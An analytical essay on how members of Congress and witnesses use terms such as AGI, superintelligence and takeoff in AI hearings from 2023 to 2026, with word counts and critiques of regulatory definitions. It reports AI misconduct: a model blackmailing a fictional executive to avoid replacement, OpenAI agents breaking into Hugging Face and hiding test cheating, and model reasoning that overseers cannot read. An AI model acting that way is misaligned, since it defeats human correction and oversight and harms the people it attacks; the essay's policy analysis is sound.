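The records are three hearing transcripts and one opening statement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) covers the hearing on 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified. The count for that hearing stops at the closing discussion of open-source models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) covers the hearing on 25 June 2025, with Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken. The House Oversight Committee's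 *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) covers the hearing on 17 September 2025, with the economist Samuel Hammond, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution and Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains the five-minute statement Kokotajlo gave to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Everyone else in the table is a member of Congress.

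| Word | Senate, July 2023 | House China committee, June 2025 | House Oversight, September 2025 | Kokotajlo, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takeoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| timeline(s) | 3 (Blumenthal, Bengio, Amodei) | 3 (Clark 2, Beall 1) | 0 | 0 |
| superintelligence | 0 | 5 (Beall 3, Torres 1, Tokuda 1) | 2 (McGuire, Turner Lee) | 1 |
| AGI | 5 (Russell) | 11 (Krishnamoorthi 5, Tokuda 3, Beall 2, Dunn 1) | 4 (Hammond 2, Turner Lee 2) | 0 |
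| intelligence explosion | 0 | 0 | 1 (Burlison) | 0 |
| self-improvement | 0 | 0 | 1 (Burlison) | 0 |

The table leaves out the abbreviation "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and related adjectives. Hammond said "superintelligent" three times and "self-improving" twice, for instance. The table also doesn't show what a speaker meant by a word. Amodei's "timelines" in 2023, for example, were estimates of how long it takes to move chip factories to the United States.

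These four records suggest that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are easier to use in Congress than "takeoff", though four are too few to show how Congress talks in general. Perhaps this is because "AGI" and "superintelligence" name things a politician can be for or against, while "takeoff" names a process that somebody has to explain first.

At a Senate hearing in July 2023, the usual phrase was "superhuman AI". Bengio used it in his opening statement, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, then used it too. Two months earlier, Blumenthal had opened a hearing with Sam Altman by playing a clone of his own voice reading text written by ChatGPT. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded the text, a warning about personal data, disinformation and inequality.

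### A date for the record

Members of the House had five minutes each to question the witnesses at the 2025 hearings and wanted to know whether Congress had to act soon, so "When?" was an obvious question. In September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard four witnesses, including Helen Toner and former OpenAI employee William Saunders (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Blumenthal called the date of AGI "the 64 billion dollar question", according to TIME, and Saunders thought AGI might come in as little as three years.

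When a witness gives a date for one AI development, people may apply it to another. In July 2023 Blumenthal told his witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, but they had not agreed on that. Amodei had given two to three years for something narrower, AI that could fill in the missing steps for a biological attack. He answered that truly autonomous AI would take longer, though maybe not a lot longer. Bengio said it could be a few years or a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research.

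At a hearing in September 2025, Representative Nancy Mace, the chair, said Elon Musk expected the singularity as early as 2026, and asked Hammond to define the word. Hammond said it could mean a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, or AI that builds its own successors, with unknown results. He called 2026 "pretty aggressive" and leaned towards 2029, a date he had read as a child in a book by Ray Kurzweil.

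A few minutes later, Representative John McGuire wrongly credited Hammond with saying the singularity would come in 2026. That was Musk's forecast, which Hammond had doubted. McGuire then asked the other witnesses for their dates, and Hammond never corrected him, so the forecast is in the official record as Hammond's.

Clark's date became firmer during a single hearing, though he never gave a probability. In his opening statement, he said he believed "powerful AI" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. When Representative Darin LaHood questioned him, he said Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" to arrive at the end of 2026. He later told Representative Ro Khanna that powerful AI "arrives" at the end of 2026 or early 2027.

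Clark also spoke to the committee about "how short the timeline is to act". Here "timeline" means the time Congress has left to act, rather than a forecast about AI. When Khanna asked how soon the country needed standard safety tests, Clark said ideally within a year, so that the tests would exist before powerful AI did.

A deadline like that doesn't require a confident forecast. If powerful AI had only a 10% chance of arriving by early 2027, a government might still want the tests ready by then, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. Clark could have asked for the same tests with a weaker prediction. But it is harder to justify a hearing with a one in ten chance, and a witness who cites those odds risks being told that Congress can wait.

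In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell's written statement includes the question of how people can keep power over entities that will "eventually" become more powerful than they are. In the shorter version he read aloud, he dropped "eventually" and described the entities as already more powerful, probably just to save time.

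Kokotajlo's testimony to senators in September 2026 gave a more careful forecast than most, with a milestone, a probability and a date. He said that AI companies could automate the whole research process "any year now" and gave this about a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. He didn't say whether the forecast assumed that governments wouldn't intervene. Six weeks later, his group's new forecast put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Senators who rely on the testimony now have an out-of-date number, which is a problem with any forecast in a permanent record.

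Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked at the hearing how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, answered "Minus 12 months," meaning it had already happened a year earlier. Researchers had seen reasoning in an OpenAI model that was partly not in English and that they couldn't fully understand.

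### A prize and a danger

At the June 2025 hearing, Beall said the United States was in two races. The first was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage. He described the second, towards artificial superintelligence, as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. He said a superintelligence might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above snails.

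Representative Ritchie Torres used the word "superintelligence" for something countries could win. He said the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. He assumed that the country would stay in control of the machine, and he gave no reason why its lead would last. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 over a similar claim, that whoever got there first would end up with overwhelming power, though that claim was about a small project rather than a country.

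Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had made a similar suggestion to another Senate committee, Armed Services, that March. In written testimony that The Washington Times (2025) quoted, he said AGI might bring a large first-mover advantage "via the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", such as an exceptional ability to break through an enemy's cyberdefences. A sudden advantage that belongs to one side and could be decisive has three of the four parts of a foom, lacking only an AI that improves itself, and the committee could consider it without hearing the word.

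Representative Jill Tokuda came closer to Beall's meaning. She called AGI a precursor to the danger from superintelligence and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time ran out, so she requested written answers.

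Other members used "AGI" to mean little more than future AI. Representative Neal Dunn asked Mahnken what strategic mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world". Mahnken gave advice that could apply to almost any technology, warning against both leaving everything to the market and regulating too much.

The two uses of "superintelligence" conflicted in an exchange about automated research. Representative Nathaniel Moran said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and asked how the United States could best "harness" this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if that system occasionally tries to blackmail people. He was referring to an experiment in which Anthropic's model threatened a fictional executive who planned to replace it.

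Moran also asked what red line China must not be allowed to cross. Beall answered that the danger starts once an AGI-level system can "take control of its own destiny" and build its successors, a description that also covered American systems. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line, but while Beall had described a point at which to stop, Moran treated it as one to reach first. He compared it to the days when the United States became a superpower and concluded that the country had to win the race.

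### Automated research in plain words

Kokotajlo had spent years writing about takeoff, but "superintelligence" was the only term from that vocabulary in his statement. He defined it as AI that is better than the best people at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. He said the companies planned to reach it by automating AI research.

He said that people at AI companies now act like managers of AI employees. If research is fully automated, they would be more like the board of a company whose entire staff is AI, and would depend on the AI's own explanations to know what was going on. Everything would be happening "faster and faster", which a forum reader would recognise as a takeoff, although the phrase gives no speed or end point.

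Unlike the witnesses of 2023, Kokotajlo could also point to an event, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He put their number at about a thousand and said an automated AI company would have swarms hundreds of times larger. The comparison makes the scale easy to imagine, but it doesn't show how much faster hundreds of thousands of agents would improve AI, which has always been the central question in the argument over takeoff.

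Liu reports that the technical term, recursive self-improvement, came up elsewhere in the hearing, and explains it as AI systems increasingly automating the research that leads to more capable ones. Under that definition it is a matter of degree and has begun, but it has not begun under the definition Clark helped write for Anthropic three months earlier.

Hammond had given the House a more technical version a year before. He saw "glimmers" of a loop in which AI systems help to build their successors, and said people should expect at least "a discontinuous leap" once AI was better at AI research than the best humans. Later, under questioning, he said no threshold would suddenly make everything look different, because AI was on a "continuous exponential". He may have meant that progress will speed up a great deal without a visible jump, but in the forums' sense of the words, his two statements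 contradict each other. He added that exponentials look flat behind you and vertical ahead. Altman had used nearly the same image in *The Gentle Singularity* in June.

In the four records, only Representative Eric Burlison said "intelligence explosion", when he read out I. J. Good's passage from 1965. According to the transcript, he ended with the line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people may ever need to make. He left out Good's condition that the machine be docile, and the omission makes Good's warning sound much more like a promise.

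Burlison then compared AI to the tractor, which let one farmer do the work of many, and said AI would magnify what individuals could do and so would still need them. This is a reasonable view of AI as a tool, but it is hard to reconcile with the passage he had just read, in which machines far surpass human intelligence.

Policy writers have also come to focus on research automation. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), examines the argument that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should build the option to slow it down. It finds evidence for rapid progress towards automation, but says much less is known about how much faster AI would then improve. The first point concerns timelines and the second takeoff, which are easier to keep apart here than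 on the forums, where one word often had to cover both.

IFP still recommends some preparation, partly because politicians may pass badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, if disruption makes the public angry. This reason does not depend on how fast AI advances.

### The White House

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Fear of China is also a large part of why the leading American company in the scenario doesn't slow down, so Vance had identified the same difficulty that *AI 2027* describes, without accepting its remedy.

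Senators were still repeating the point at the September 2026 hearing. Joni Ernst said that if the United States paused, China would not. Gallego doubted this and asked why China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents loose in its own economy.

In August 2025 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, used the forum word "takeoff" to argue against the forums' conclusion. He wrote on X that "doomer" predictions had assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He said the leading models were instead performing about equally well, and companies kept overtaking one another.

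This is a fair argument against a foom, and Hanson had been making a version of it since 2008. It is a weaker argument against takeoff in general. In Christiano's slow takeoff, many companies compete closely throughout, so he would expect several of them to be level. August 2025 was also too early to say that the takeoff forecast in *AI 2027* had failed, because the forecast was for 2027.

Sacks could have improved the argument by naming a date by which a rapid takeoff should have become apparent. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence against his optimism about speed. It doesn't weaken his point about competition, because METR studied only one company.

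On 29 September 2026, the day before Kokotajlo testified, the White House issued an executive order telling federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to *What's In A Name?*, a note published in November by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

Under the order, an agency that uses a simple program to sort its mail could correctly report that it uses Super Intelligence. The next day, Kokotajlo used "superintelligence" in its older, much narrower sense and defined it as he did so. Later witnesses who use the word would be wise to define it too. The order also makes counts like the one in the table above unreliable, because the phrase will now appear in federal documents that have nothing to do with powerful AI.

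### What a rule can check

Rules need more precise wording than speeches because companies must be able to tell whether a rule applies to them. In May 2023, Altman proposed an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, which would require someone to choose that scale and a way to measure it.

Amodei focused on this difficulty that July. He told the senators that if nobody can measure a risk, any regulatory apparatus the government sets up will be "a rubber stamp". Bengio thought companies probably had different ideas of what a dangerous system was. He wanted the government to write a definition, and accepted that it would have to keep changing. He was right that the definition must be both written down and revised, but these demands conflict. A company needs to know in advance which tests its model must pass, but a fixed test stops measuring the danger once models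 become too advanced for it.

The definitions of AGI that Congress has heard would be hard to enforce. Russell described machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension". *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) gives OpenAI's definition, highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told the China committee that AGI meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention.

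Suppose a system does every office job as well as a typical professional, can't control a robot, and waits for a person to approve each step.

| Definition | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|
| Russell | no, unless physical skill isn't "relevant" |
| OpenAI, from Saunders | no; it equals people without outperforming them, and it isn't highly autonomous |
| Krishnamoorthi | unclear; it may be able to act alone but doesn't have permission |

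Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. If a law used his spoken definition, a company might try to avoid the law by adding an approval button.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. One condition in the definition is that the AI can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks. A system that most forecasters would call AGI would meet that condition, but Beall and Kokotajlo set the threshold for superintelligence far higher.

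Rules about self-improvement have the same problem with human approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a red line that an international group of scientists suggested in 2024, under which AI should not improve itself or other AI unless people explicitly approve the change and help make it. The paper notes that nobody has settled what makes approval meaningful. If an engineer approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day, she has less than a minute for each and may understand very few of them. Kokotajlo quoted an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who said he barely looks at raw code any more.

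The EU's AI Act avoids these arguments by using a numerical threshold. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A company can calculate this before training starts. But the threshold measures the amount of computation, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then a year after a model is trained at the threshold, a developer can match it with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold.

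The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists capabilities to consider, including the automation of AI research and development. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, also uses the term "general-purpose AI". The category includes products already on sale, so officials can regulate or study them without first deciding whether AGI exists.

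In his proposal to the Senate, Kokotajlo said OpenAI and Anthropic were each using around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to something like 10%. An inspector could check the limit if everyone agreed on what counts as research. The cut would leave a company with a fifth of its previous computing power for research. If its total computing power then tripled every year, research would return to the old level in about a year and a half, so the share would have to keep falling to prevent this.

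His second test was whether the trend in progress towards automated research bends downwards. This is closer to what he cares about, but it works only if someone outside the companies can measure the trend. OpenAI had given METR six days on its premises to investigate one incident.

In 2023, Russell suggested requiring developers to use a kill switch if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. The rule didn't depend on a forecast or a definition of AGI. Three years later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, according to METR's president, Chris Painter. Russell's rule would have covered that regardless of anyone's views on takeoff, but only after the break-in had begun. Painter also testified that the agents spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their tests, so someone at OpenAI would have had to notice what was happening before using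 the switch.
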